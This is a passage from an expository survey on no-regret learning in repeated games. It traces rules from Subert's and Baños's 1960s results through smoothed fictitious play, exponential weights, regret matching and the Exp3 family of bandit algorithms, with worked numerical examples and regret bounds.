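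Subert left open whether the average converges almost surely in general. He proved that it does when Nature draws its moves independently from one fixed distribution, provided that p_n falls slightly more slowly than the main theorem requires. This case includes the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among experiments with unknown probabilities of failure. The player's average number of failures then converges to the lowest of these probabilities.

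For bounded losses, the expected average loss differs from the benchmark by at most the order of the larger of two quantities. The first is the average of the test probabilities so far, which reflects the extra loss from testing. The second is 1/√(n × p_n), which reflects the errors in the records. More testing raises the first and lowers the second. Setting p_n = 1/n^(1/3) makes both of order 1/n^(1/3). If the losses are unbounded but their third moments have a common bound, Subert's best rate is 1/n^(1/4).

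Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many rounds with bounded losses and sixteen times as many with unbounded losses, compared with four times for Blackwell's and Hannan's rules. Subert attributes part of the difference to ignoring everything the player observes in active plays, a choice he made mainly to simplify the proofs.

### An opponent who reacts

The guarantee fails if the opponent can react to the player's moves. Subert credits Thomas Cover with a counterexample in matching pennies, where the player loses 1 if the coins differ and nothing if they match. In each round, the opponent shows the opposite of what the player showed in the previous round.

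The player then avoids a loss only when its action changes from one round to the next. The records stay the same between two successive active plays, so the player repeats its action and loses. Only a test can change the action, and each test causes at most two changes, one going into the test round and one coming out of it. With p_n = 1/n^(1/3), the rule makes about 700 tests in 10,000 rounds, so the player avoids a loss in at most about 1,400 rounds. A player who tossed a fair coin every round would avoid 5,000 losses on average. In a million rounds, the rule makes about 15,000 tests, and the player avoids a loss in at most about 3% of rounds. Its average loss tends to 1, although V is 1/2.

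The opponent doesn't have to compute which action leads, because the player's last action nearly always reveals it. Hannan prevents this by adding fresh noise in every round, but the noise in Subert's records comes from past tests and stays the same until the next test. Testing less often makes the player more predictable, and the theorem requires the probability of a test to fall to zero.

### Baños's theorem on pseudo-games

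Alfredo Baños solved the problem of reactive opponents in a 1967 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, and published the result the following year. Baños called a game in which at least one player lacks complete information a pseudo-game. The player has m ≥ 2 actions and knows only what they are. After each round, the player learns its own loss, which may be random, but sees nothing of the opponent's play. The opponent may have infinitely many moves, knows the whole game, and sees the player's past losses and past mixed strategies.

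The theorem requires a common bound on the second moments of the losses, along with a technical condition that makes the relevant probabilities well defined. For each m, there is then a class of rules with the following property. If the player uses any rule in the class, then whatever rule the opponent uses,

probability that the upper limit of (X_1 + … + X_N)/N is at most V = 1

where X_j is the player's loss in round j. In terms of payoffs, the lower limit of the average payoff is almost surely at least v. The rule depends on the number of actions but not on the game, so a player can use it without knowing V. In the long run, the player can guarantee as much as a player who knows the game and repeats a maxmin strategy.

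Baños's guarantee is stronger than Subert's in that it covers reactive opponents and holds almost surely, but its benchmark is weaker. Subert points out that Baños's rule need not do as well as the best single action, even against Nature. The only rule Subert knew of that met this stronger benchmark against both Nature and reactive opponents was Blackwell's, which needs far more information. He left open whether a player who sees only its own losses could do the same.

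### Why the player holds a mixed strategy fixed

Baños's rules divide the rounds into intervals of increasing length. The n-th interval has n^α rounds, rounded down to a whole number, where α is greater than 1. With α = 2, the first interval is round 1, the second is rounds 2 to 5, and the third is rounds 6 to 14. The player keeps the same mixed strategy throughout an interval but draws a new action from it in every round. It then uses what it has observed so far to choose the mixed strategy for the next interval.

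The loss in a single round is very weak evidence about a mixed strategy, because it depends on which action the player happened to draw. Over many rounds, this luck mostly averages out. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality implies that the average loss over 100 rounds has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the strategy's worst expected loss by more than 0.15. Over 10,000 rounds, the corresponding margin is 0.015.

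The player's losses can show that a strategy is not a maxmin strategy, but they cannot confirm that it is one. Suppose the player instead shows heads with probability 0.8. If the opponent always shows tails, the average loss is close to 0.8, and the player learns that this strategy is not a maxmin strategy. If the opponent always shows heads, the average loss is close to 0.2, which does not show how the strategy would do against tails. An opponent could make a poor strategy look good for a while, but only by giving the player rounds with low losses.

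In a simplified scheme based on this, a player has a list of mixed strategies and records its average loss in the rounds in which it used each one. In most intervals it uses the strategy with the lowest average so far, and it occasionally tries each of the others again. If a maxmin strategy is on the list, the player keeps returning to it, so that strategy's average eventually stays at or below V plus a small margin. Any strategy that the player prefers must have an average at least as low. Securing V doesn't require a fair comparison of the strategies, which these averages don't provide because they come from different periods, in which the opponent may have behaved differently.

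When an opponent starts to counter a strategy that used to do well, the player may get low payoffs for a whole interval before it can respond. The intervals must become long, but each must also become a small share of all the rounds so far. Giving interval n a length of n^α achieves both. With α = 2, interval 100 has 10,000 rounds, which is about 3% of the 338,350 rounds up to its end. If each interval were twice as long as the one before, the latest would always make up about half of all rounds, and one bad interval could ruin the average payoff.

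Baños also looked for a rate at which the average loss converges almost surely, and found that α = (m + 2)/m gives a good partition. α is therefore 2 with two actions, 1.5 with four and 1.2 with ten. With more actions there are more mixed strategies to consider, and a smaller α gives more, shorter intervals. In a million rounds, a player with two actions goes through about 144 intervals, the last about 20,000 rounds long. A player with ten actions goes through about 760, the last about 2,900 rounds long.

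### Players without a prior

Nimrod Megiddo reached the same guarantee by a different approach in *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information Played with Non-Bayesian Players* (1980, though an economics archive lists it under 2010). Bayesian players who don't know the game start with a probability for each game it might be, update these probabilities as they play, and judge a strategy by its expected result. Megiddo's players start without these probabilities. A player may know only how many actions it has, but it learns its own payoff after every round and remembers everything it has observed. Megiddo constructed a strategy for which, with probability 1, the lower limit of the average payoff is at least what the player could guarantee if it knew the game.

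Shimkin and Shwartz (1996), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Strategies in Repeated Games Part II*, use the phrase "strong non-Bayesian sense" for a requirement that must hold in every possible state of nature. Unlike Megiddo's player, theirs observes the opponent's moves. Subert's two games show how this standard differs from the Bayesian one. If a player gives game 2 a probability of 99%, always playing B loses nothing in game 2 and at most 1/2 per round in game 1, so the expected loss under the prior is at most 0.005 per round. The plan still fails the non-Bayesian standard, however unlikely the player thought game 1 was, because V is 1/4 in game 1 and the plan can lose 1/2 per round there.

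Subert's and Baños's theorems are also non-Bayesian in this sense, since neither rule uses a prior. Megiddo's theorem differs from Baños's mainly in its setting, which is the theory of repeated games, where any of the players may be uninformed. Baños considered one uninformed player with random losses against an opponent who knows everything. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game follow rules with this guarantee, the average payoff converges to v even though neither player knows the game. It also converges to v when both players are universally consistent.

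### Correct but slow

Later researchers accepted these results but considered the procedures impractical. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995), in *Gambling in a rigged casino*, called Baños's and Megiddo's strategies "extremely inefficient" and presented a much faster rule, whose expected average payoff approaches v at a rate of 1/T^(1/3). Kuminov and Tennenholtz (2008), in *As Safe As It Gets*, credit Baños and Megiddo with proving that a player can reach its safety level in any repeated game while seeing only its own payoffs, but describe the algorithm as "highly inefficient".

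Searching among mixed strategies takes so long because there are so many of them. If all probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 11 with two actions, 286 with four and 92,378 with ten. With Baños's interval lengths for ten actions, trying each of the 92,378 once would take about 38 billion rounds. Subert's rule needs only ten records in the same game, one for each action, but it does not protect the player from an opponent who reacts.

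## 1993 to 2001: smoothed fictitious play, exponential weights and regret matching

In the 1990s, economists and computer scientists went back to the easier case of full feedback and found rules that are simple and fast.

The economists wanted to explain how people come to play equilibrium strategies. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) ask when players who try to raise their own payoffs while learning how others play will reach an equilibrium. The computer scientists, among them Vladimir Vovk, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, wanted a program that could take advice from many forecasters and do almost as well as the best of them on any sequence of data. If we treat each forecaster as an action and the accuracy of its advice as the payoff, this is the problem of keeping regret low. Both groups came to weight each action by an exponential function of its past success.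 By 1997, Fudenberg and Levine had listed seven computer science papers on "worst case analysis" as closely connected to their own work.

### Cautious fictitious play

Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, wanted a learning rule to be safe and consistent. Safety means that the learner should earn nearly the minmax payoff whatever the opponents do, which here means v because the opponents' moves may be correlated. Consistency means that the learner should earn nearly as much as its best reply to the opponents' frequencies, so that it plays almost optimally against someone with stable habits. In matching pennies, the even mix is safe but not consistent. Fictitious play is not safe, although it does well against stable habits.

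Their rule replaces the abrupt choice in fictitious play with a gradual one. If q stands for the frequencies of the opponents' past moves, the learner plays action a with probability

exp(κ u(a, q)) / (sum of exp(κ u(a′, q)) over all actions a′)

The number κ sets how sharply the learner favours the better action. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies has shown heads in 60% of past rounds. Always showing heads would then have earned the learner an average of 0.6 per round, and always showing tails 0.4. The learner shows heads with probability 0.55 if κ = 1 and 0.88 if κ = 10. As κ grows, the rule approaches ordinary fictitious play.

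Faure and Benaïm (2011), in *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, state the theorem as follows: for every ε > 0, any large enough κ keeps the upper limit of average regret at or below ε, almost surely, against every opponent. Since the average payoff is at least v minus the average regret, this bound on regret (consistency) also secures the learner v − ε (safety).

The exponential formula gives the mixed strategy p that maximises u(p, q) plus 1/κ times the entropy of p, which measures how evenly p spreads its probability. Entropy is 0 for a single action and ln m for an even mix of m actions, so the learner gives up at most (ln m)/κ of expected payoff against q to be less predictable. Other smooth functions can replace entropy, provided they are steep enough near zero probability to keep every action's probability above zero.

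Hannan's random noise gives the same kind of rule. *Learning and Equilibrium* notes that if the noise in each action's payoff has an extreme-value distribution, the exponential formula gives the exact probability that each action has the highest noisy payoff. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) cites a more general result by Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm that, under mild conditions, a function like entropy can reproduce the effect of random noise.

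### The bound for exponential weights

The computer scientists usually applied the exponential to total payoffs instead of averages. Let S_t(a) be the total payoff that action a would have earned in the first t rounds. The weight of a after those rounds is exp(η S_t(a)), where η > 0 is the learning rate. In the next round, the learner plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. Cautious fictitious play is the same rule with a learning rate of κ/(t − 1) in round t, because the average payoff is the total divided by the t − 1 past rounds.

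The proof, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also give, follows the sum of all the weights, called the potential. Call it W_t. At the start every total is 0, so W_0 = m. The potential after T rounds is at least the weight of the best single action, so

ln(W_T / W_0) ≥ η × (max over a of S_T(a)) − ln m

The potential can also grow only as fast as the learner's own payoff allows. Round t multiplies the weight of a by exp(η u(a, b_t)). Since the learner's probabilities are shares of the total weight, W_t / W_(t−1) is the expected value of exp(η × payoff) in that round. A lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding says that for payoffs between 0 and 1, the logarithm of this expected value is at most η times the expected payoff, plus η²/8. Adding this up over all rounds gives

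ln(W_T / W_0) ≤ η × ( u(p_1, b_1) + … + u(p_T, b_T) ) + η²T/8

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η, we get

expected regret ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/8

If any one action does well, the potential must grow, and it cannot grow much unless the learner does well too. The bound is lowest at η = √(8 (ln m)/T), where it equals √((T ln m)/2).

In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, m is 2, the best η is about 0.0235 and the bound is about 59, or 0.006 per round. The corresponding bounds are 100 for Blackwell's rule and 283 for Hannan's with uniform noise. No rule can have a bound below about 40.

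Each term of the bound corresponds to a type of opponent. An opponent who always shows heads causes a regret of about 30 points, close to (ln m)/η, because the learner takes time to shift its probability to the better action. An opponent who alternates between tails and heads causes a regret of about 29 points, close to ηT/8, because the learner slightly favours the wrong action in every second round. An opponent who alternates for 9,700 rounds and then shows heads for the last 300 combines both effects and causes an expected regret of about 58 points. The bound for this rule is therefore nearly tight when there are two actions.

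The advantage of exponential weights over Blackwell's rule grows with the number of actions, because the bound depends on ln m instead of m − 1. In the four-action game with 96 worthless actions added, v is 2/7 and payoffs go up to 2, which doubles both regret bounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the maxmin total is about 2,857, and exponential weights guarantee an expected total of at least about 2,550. The bound for Blackwell's rule guarantees less than 900.

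### From expected payoffs to an almost sure guarantee

The best η depends on T, but a learner may not know how long the game will last. It can start over with a new η in blocks of doubling length, which computer scientists call the doubling trick, or it can lower η a little in every round. If η_t is the learning rate in round t and never rises, the same argument gives

expected regret ≤ (ln m)/η_T + (η_1 + … + η_T)/8

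The extra step uses the quantity (1/η) ln(W/m), a kind of average of the actions' totals that gives more weight to higher totals. This extra weight shrinks as the learning rate η falls, so lowering η between rounds can only reduce the quantity. With η_t = 2√((ln m)/t), the bound is √(T ln m) for every T. In matching pennies this is about 83 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 59 for a learner who knew T from the start.

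This bound is still on expected payoffs and, as with Hannan's rule, it also covers reactive opponents. If the learner's draws are unlucky, its actual total can fall below u(p_1, b_1) + … + u(p_T, b_T). By the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, it falls short by more than √(T ln T) with probability at most 1/T².

The sum of 1/T² over all T is finite. The Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, then says that with probability 1 such a shortfall happens for only finitely many T. From some round on, therefore,

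average payoff ≥ v − √((ln m)/T) − √((ln T)/T)

Both corrections tend to zero, so the learner secures v almost surely. After a million rounds of matching pennies, they total less than 0.005, and most of that is an allowance for bad luck.

### Why a fixed amount of smoothing leaves an error

The bound for changing learning rates also shows what happens in cautious fictitious play. A learning rate of about κ/t gives an average expected regret of at most roughly

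(ln m)/κ + κ(1 + ln T)/(8T)

The second term disappears as T grows, but the first does not, and the learner can actually lose part of that amount. If an opponent in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.6 in every round, always showing heads earns 0.6 on average. A learner with κ = 10 keeps showing tails about 12% of the time and earns 0.576 on average, however long it plays.

A higher κ reduces the permanent error but increases the second term. With κ = 1,000, the permanent error in matching pennies is at most 0.0007, but after 10,000 rounds the second term is still about 0.13. The rule is then so close to fictitious play that an opponent can exploit it for a long time before the averages become stable enough to protect the learner.

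A natural approach is to start with a low κ and raise it. Drew Fudenberg and Satoru Takahashi asked whether the resulting rule is consistent, and Faure and Benaïm proved that it is if κ tends to infinity but is at most t^ν in round t, for some ν < 1. Their theorem also covers smooth functions other than entropy. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* points out that this rule needs no doubling trick. For the exponential version with κ = t^ν, both parts of the bound vanish, since the first is about (ln m)/T^ν and the second is of order 1/T^(1−ν). They shrink at the same rate when ν = 1/2, which gives the familiar 1/√T.

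The condition ν < 1 matters, as Faure and Benaïm's counterexample with κ = t shows. The opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, and the learner starts with a slight belief in tails, as if it had seen a third of a head and two thirds of a tail. The learner matches the opponent with probability about 0.42 when the opponent plays heads and 0.34 when it plays tails, which averages 0.38 instead of 0.5. Because the learning rate stays at 1, each new observation noticeably changes the learner's choice. The bound allows an average regret of 1/8 in this case, and the opponent forces about 0.122.

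### Regret matching

In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), Hart and Mas-Colell return to the rule that Blackwell's theorem gives for the regret vector. The learner plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, and may play any action if no regret is positive. The rule has no exponential and no smoothing parameter.

Here are six rounds of matching pennies, in which the learner plays heads and tails with equal probability when neither has positive regret. The two regret columns show total regret before each round.

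| Round | Regret for heads | Regret for tails | Probability of heads | Learner shows | Opponent shows | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | tails | heads | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | heads | tails | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | heads | tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | tails | tails | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | tails | heads | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | heads | heads | 1 |

After round 6, both regrets are 1. The opponent has shown each side three times, so either fixed action would have earned 3, while the learner earned 2.

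In rounds 2 and 5 only one regret is positive, so the learner's action is certain, and an opponent who knows the rule can make it lose. But the loss raises the other regret to 1, and the learner starts to mix again. In round 4 the learner matches the opponent by showing tails, and the regret for heads falls because heads would have lost.

When κ is high, smoothed fictitious play gives the best action a probability close to 1 and every other action a small positive probability. Regret matching gives substantial probability to every action that would have beaten the learner's actual average payoff, and none to the rest. Hart and Mas-Colell describe this as playing better replies instead of best replies.

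The name is ambiguous because the main procedure in the same paper is also a form of regret matching. In that procedure, the learner usually repeats its last action j. It switches to another action k with probability proportional to its regret for not having played k every time it played j in the past. If every player does this, the frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. The procedure does not protect a player who uses it alone. Hart and Mas-Colell warn that adversaries who know it could keep that player's regrets positive.

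### A general class of rules

Smoothed fictitious play and regret matching look different, so Hart and Mas-Colell asked what makes a rule universally consistent. For rules that choose probabilities based on the vector x of current regrets, they proved that two conditions are enough whenever some regret is positive.

1. The probabilities are proportional to the slopes of some smooth function P(x), called a potential. In particular, they change continuously with the regrets.
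2. The average of the regrets, weighted by these probabilities, is positive. In other words, the mixed strategy would have earned more against the opponents' past moves than the learner actually did.

The potential measures how far the regrets are from the target, where none is above zero. Playing each action with probability proportional to the potential's slope in that action's regret pushes the regrets towards the target. Blackwell's proof uses the same idea, with ordinary distance as the potential.

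The class includes every rule that makes probabilities proportional to a fixed positive power of the positive regrets. With regrets of 30 for heads and 10 for tails, the first power gives heads a probability of 0.75, the second 0.9 and the fourth 0.988. Each action can also have its own function of regret, and an action with a higher regret need not have a higher probability.

Very high powers come close to fictitious play, which always chooses an action with the highest regret. Fictitious play is outside the class because a tiny change in the regrets can move all the probability from one action to another. A rule that mixes evenly over all actions with positive regret has the same defect. In matching pennies, an opponent can show tails whenever both regrets are positive and heads whenever only the regret for tails is positive. The learner's average payoff is then about 1/3, well below v.

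Hart and Mas-Colell also explain why smoothed fictitious play has a permanent error. The best reply to past frequencies does not depend on what the learner earned, and they prove that no rule can satisfy both conditions unless it depends on the learner's average payoff. A learner can make the error vanish by taking its own payoffs into account, as in regret matching, or by changing the amount of smoothing over time.

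### When fictitious play works after all

Unsmoothed fictitious play is consistent whenever the share of rounds in which the learner changes its action tends to zero. Fudenberg and Levine proved this, as did Monderer, Samet and Sela (1997) independently in *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes*.

Hannan's imaginary player, who counts the opponents' present move before choosing, gives a short proof. That player earns at least as much as the best single action. In each round, it plays what the fictitious player will play one round later, so the two differ only when the fictitious player is about to switch. With payoffs between 0 and 1, each such round costs at most 1, and therefore

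regret ≤ number of switches

An opponent who always shows heads causes at most one switch. In 10,000 rounds, one who shows heads once, tails twice, heads four times and so on causes about a dozen switches, and one who tosses a fair coin causes about 80. But an opponent who alternates between heads and tails can make the learner switch in every round, and then the bound is useless. The condition depends on how the opponents play, so the learner cannot be sure in advance that it will hold.

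Fictitious play can earn less than v even when the players have the same interests. In an example by Monderer and colleagues, two players each choose between two actions, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, so v is 1/2. If both use fictitious play and start with different actions, they always switch at the same time, so they never match and always earn 0. Yet each expects to earn 1/2, because the other has chosen both actions about equally often.

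Monderer and colleagues call a related fact the Rosy Theorem: a fictitious player always expects to earn at least as much in the next round as it has averaged so far. The difference between the two is the learner's average regret, so the regret of fictitious play is never negative. Monderer and colleagues apply this to two-player zero-sum games in which both players use fictitious play. Robinson's theorem about frequencies implies that the players' expected payoffs converge to v and −v. Each player's average payoff is at most what it expects, and the two averages sum to zero, so they deduce that the averages also converge to v and −v.

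They also show that the problem disappears in continuous time. A player who can react at any instant switches exactly when two actions are tied, so the player loses no payoff by switching. The weakness of fictitious play thus comes from the one-round delay between seeing a move and responding to it.

### Learning from patterns

A learner can be universally consistent and still ignore a pattern as obvious as strict alternation between heads and tails. Fudenberg and Levine proposed a stronger standard in 1999, conditional consistency, to address this. The learner sorts rounds into categories, using only what it knows before the opponents move. It then tries to do nearly as well as if it had known the frequencies of the opponents' actions within each category.

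For example, the learner can put rounds that follow heads in one category and those that follow tails in another, and run a separate smoothed fictitious play in each. The alternating opponent always plays tails in the first category and heads in the second, so the learner soon predicts almost every move. With exponential weights in each category, the total regret over two categories of 5,000 rounds is at most about 83. The learner's expected score is therefore at least 9,917 points out of 10,000, instead of about 5,000.

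Fudenberg and Levine's opening example gives 0 as the minimax payoff of matching pennies, but 0 is the maxmin payoff in pure strategies. The maxmin payoff in mixed strategies, v, is 1/2, and the learner keeps this guarantee when it sorts rounds into categories. Low regret within a category secures an average payoff of nearly v over the rounds in that category, so the average over all categories is also nearly v.

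With more categories, the learner can detect more patterns but has less evidence about each category. The regret bound is √2 times as high with two equally common categories as with one, and ten times as high with a hundred. Fudenberg and Levine require the number of categories in use to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If every round had its own category, the learner would have to predict every move, which no rule can do.

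Categories also let a learner test a hunch at little risk. Suppose it believes that opponents tend to repeat their last move. It can sort rounds by that move and begin with a strong prior belief in repetition, as if it had already seen many examples. At first it plays exactly as the hunch suggests. If the opponent alternates instead, the evidence eventually outweighs the prior and the learner starts to predict the alternation. Fudenberg and Levine prove that for any deterministic rule and any small ε, some rule of this kind is conditionally consistent up to a small error and never does more than ε worse than the original rule. This holds for any set of weights that sum to 1 and decline from each round to the next, so the learner risks little in the short run too.

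The new standard still holds the opponents' moves fixed. A player who always defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma therefore meets it for any set of categories, even against a Tit-for-Tat opponent who would have rewarded cooperation.

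## 1995 to 2015: the guarantee from own payoffs alone, at a known speed

Exponential weights and regret matching need full feedback, but a player who sees only its own payoff has to estimate what its other actions would have earned. In 1995, Auer and colleagues found a fast way to do this that also works against reactive opponents. They described the player as a gambler facing K slot machines whose payoffs an adversary controls, which is why own-payoff feedback is also called bandit feedback. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) improved the average rate from 1/T^(1/3) to 1/√T.

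### The Exp3 algorithm

Their basic rule is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The player gives each of its K actions a weight of 1 and chooses a number γ between 0 and 1, the share of exploration. Each round has four steps.

1. Give action a the probability p(a) = (1 − γ) × (its share of the total weight) + γ/K.
2. Draw an action from these probabilities and observe its payoff x.
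3. Estimate the payoff of the drawn action as x/p(a), and that of every other action as 0.
4. Multiply the weight of each action by exp(γ/K × its estimated payoff).

Suppose that, in matching pennies, heads has weight 3, tails has weight 1, and γ = 0.1. The player then shows heads with probability 0.725 and tails with probability 0.275. If it shows tails and earns 1, the estimate for tails is 1/0.275, or about 3.6, and the weight of tails rises by 20%. If it shows heads and earns 1, the estimate for heads is about 1.4, and the weight of heads rises by 7%.

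The division corrects for how rarely the player sees each payoff. An action that would pay x has an estimate of x/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected estimate is

p × x/p + (1 − p) × 0 = x

The estimate is therefore unbiased for any p. Subert's rule already corrected its test results in this way, but it learned only from test rounds, while Exp3 learns from every round.

The drawback is the variance, x²/p − x². For a payoff of 1, it is 1 when p = 1/2 and 99 when p = 1/100. Exploration limits the variance by keeping every probability at or above γ/K, so no estimate exceeds K/γ.

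Exploration also prevents the player from getting stuck on one action. Suppose the opponent shows heads for 1,000 rounds and tails from then on. If a player without exploration multiplies weights by exp(0.05 × estimate), the weight of tails is about e^(−50) times that of heads after the first 1,000 rounds. Showing heads then earns 0, which leaves all weights unchanged, so the player goes on showing heads practically forever. A player with exploration sometimes shows tails, earns 1 and adds a large estimate to the total for tails.

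### What the missing information costs

The proof follows the total weight, as it does under full feedback, but with estimated payoffs. The new difficulty is a term that contains the squares of the estimates, each multiplied by the probability of its action. The expected contribution of an action to this term is

p × (p × (x/p)²) = x²

This is at most 1, however small p is, because a rare action with a huge estimate also has little influence on the player's choices. The K actions together contribute at most K per round. The result is

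expected regret ≤ (e − 1)γT + (K ln K)/γ

The best γ makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of 2.63√(TK ln K). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, γ is about 0.009, so the player explores in about 90 rounds, and the bound is about 310. With the same numbers of actions and rounds, the bound is 59 for exponential weights with full feedback and 1,232 under the 1995 analysis.

Some of the difference between 310 and 59 comes from the method of proof. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) cites a bound of √(2TK ln K), about 167 in this example, for a version of Exp3 that estimates losses (1 minus the payoff) instead of payoffs and doesn't explore at all. This version is less likely to get stuck, because a favourite action that turns bad accumulates losses and so loses weight even if the player tries nothing else.

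No rule can avoid the factor √K. Auer and colleagues prove that for every rule there are payoffs that cause an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20, if T is at least K. In their proof, each action gives a payoff of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one action, chosen at random, whose probability is slightly higher. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, this good action's advantage is 0.025. A player who tries all actions equally often sees each 100 times. The average of 100 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 0.05, twice the advantage, so the good action is hard to find. Under full feedback, the player would see 10,000 results for every action.

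This left a gap of order √(ln K) between the two bounds. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck closed it in 2009 with a rule called INF, as Pogodin and Lattimore (2019) describe in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*. INF replaces the entropy behind exponential weights with a sum of square roots of the probabilities.

### Playing an unknown game

A player applies Exp3 to a repeated game by treating its own actions as the slot machines. The player doesn't need to know who the opponents are, how many actions they have or what they did.

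Regret is harder to interpret when the opponent is reactive, because the payoffs that other actions would have earned depend on the player's earlier draws. The proof of the Exp3 bound still shows that, for each fixed action a, the player's expected total payoff is at least the expected value of u(a, b_1) + … + u(a, b_T), minus the bound. This is weaker than a comparison with the best action in each run, but it is enough for the guarantee of v, because the earlier argument that averages over a maxmin strategy still applies.

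In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, Exp3 thus earns an expected total payoff of at least 4,690 against any opponent, including Cover's, who defeats Subert's rule by showing the opposite of the player's last action. Exp3 draws a new action at random each round, so its last action is little help in predicting its next.

Auer and colleagues state their theorem on unknown games for a variant called Exp3.1, which doesn't need to know T. It starts with γ = 1 and a guess at how much the best action will earn. Whenever an estimated total gets close to the guess, it restarts with half the γ and four times the guess. For payoffs between 0 and 1,

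expected total ≥ vT − 10.5√(TK ln K) − 13.8K − 2K ln K

With two actions, the expected average payoff is at least v − 0.127 after 10,000 rounds and v − 0.0124 after a million. The bound doesn't depend on the number of opposing moves, and the player stores only one weight and one estimated total per action.

### Why a good average over runs is not enough

A bound on expected regret allows a few runs with very high regret if regret in the others is low enough to compensate. This happens with the version of Exp3 that uses losses and doesn't explore.

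Suppose that for 5,000 rounds action A loses nothing and action B loses 0.3 per round. For the next 5,000 rounds, A loses 1 per round and B loses nothing. B is better overall because it loses 1,500 in total and A loses 5,000. In the first half, the probability of B drops every time the player draws it. If it has dropped to 1/80,000 and the player draws B again, the estimated loss for that round is 0.3 × 80,000 = 24,000. A loses only 5,000 in the second half, which is too little to offset this estimate, so the player never returns to B and its regret is about 3,500. In most other runs, the player switches to B soon enough to lose less than either fixed action, so its regret is negative. The expected regret stays low, but for suitable losses of this kind the probability of such a failure does not shrink as T grows.

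Pogodin and Lattimore prove that for a large class of rules with these estimates, the variance of regret is typically of order T², the worst possible order for bounded losses. Explicit exploration helps by capping the estimates. But Auer and colleagues calculate that with γ of order 1/√T, the regret of Exp3 might still reach order T^(3/4) (1,000 for T = 10,000), although its expected value is only of order √T.

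### How much exploration is enough

A player who wants a guarantee for unlimited play can lower the exploration probability γ_t over time. These probabilities must sum to infinity, because otherwise exploration almost surely stops at some point and the player may miss any later change. Their average must also tend to zero, because exploring can lower a round's payoff by up to 1.

Exp3 needs a third condition because its estimates are noisy. An estimate in round t has a variance of at most K/γ_t, so the error in an estimated total after T rounds has a standard deviation of at most √(K/γ_1 + … + K/γ_T). This bound has to grow more slowly than T.

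| Exploration probability in round t | Expected exploring rounds in 10,000 | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | Exploration keeps costing up to 0.05 per round |
| 1/t^(1/3) | about 700 | Average regret vanishes |
| 1/√t | about 200 | Average regret vanishes |
| 1/t | about 10 | Errors in the estimates may not average out |
| 1/t² | fewer than 2 | Exploration stops |

All three conditions hold for γ_t = 1/t^c with c between 0 and 1. If the player also sets the learning rate to γ_t/K, the average error of the estimates vanishes almost surely by the strong law for martingales. The proof for exponential weights then shows that average regret also vanishes almost surely, even against reactive opponents, so Exp3 with slowly falling exploration is a safe rule.

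This argument gives a slower rate than the bound on expected regret. Exploration lowers the total payoff by an amount of order T^(1−c), and the noise is of order T^((1+c)/2). These orders are equal at c = 1/3, which gives an average regret of order 1/T^(1/3), the same rate as for Subert's rule. To reach the rate of 1/√T in nearly every run, the player needs estimates that vary less.

### Exp3.P adds a bonus for uncertainty

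Auer and colleagues solved this problem with Exp3.P, which deliberately overestimates payoffs. In every round, it adds a bonus proportional to 1/(p(a)√(KT)) to the estimate of each action, including those it did not draw. An action that the player rarely chooses has a low p(a) and gets a large bonus. With probability at least 1 − δ, no action's estimated total with its bonuses then falls below its true total, so bad luck cannot make the player write off a good action. With the same probability, regret is at most

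4√(KT ln(KT/δ)) + 4√((5/3)KT ln K) + 8 ln(KT/δ)

With two actions and δ = 1%, this is about 2,880 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.29 per round, which is too large to be useful. After a million rounds, it is about 0.03 per round.

With the doubling trick, the player doesn't need to know T. Auer and colleagues conclude that average regret then goes to zero almost surely, and that the player is universally consistent in an unknown game. They prove this for payoffs fixed in advance and leave the reader the "easy but lengthy" extension to reactive opponents. The result answers the question Subert left open in 1967 about matching the best single action from a player's own losses alone.

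Exp3.P still explores explicitly, which wastes many rounds when most actions are bad. In the four-action game with 96 worthless actions added, its recommended γ for 10,000 rounds is about 0.33, so it would spend about 3,300 rounds exploring, 96% of them on worthless actions. According to Neu, researchers widely believed that a high-probability guarantee required such exploration, typically for on the order of √(KT) rounds or more.

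### Exp3-IX changes only the estimate

Neu showed that it does not. His rule, Exp3-IX, is the version of Exp3 that uses losses and has no uniform exploration, with one change: it estimates the loss of the drawn action as

loss / (p + γ)

instead of loss/p. "IX" stands for implicit exploration. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes the method as "merely pretending to explore". Explicit exploration changes the probabilities of the actions, whereas implicit exploration changes the loss estimates, and both reduce the variance.

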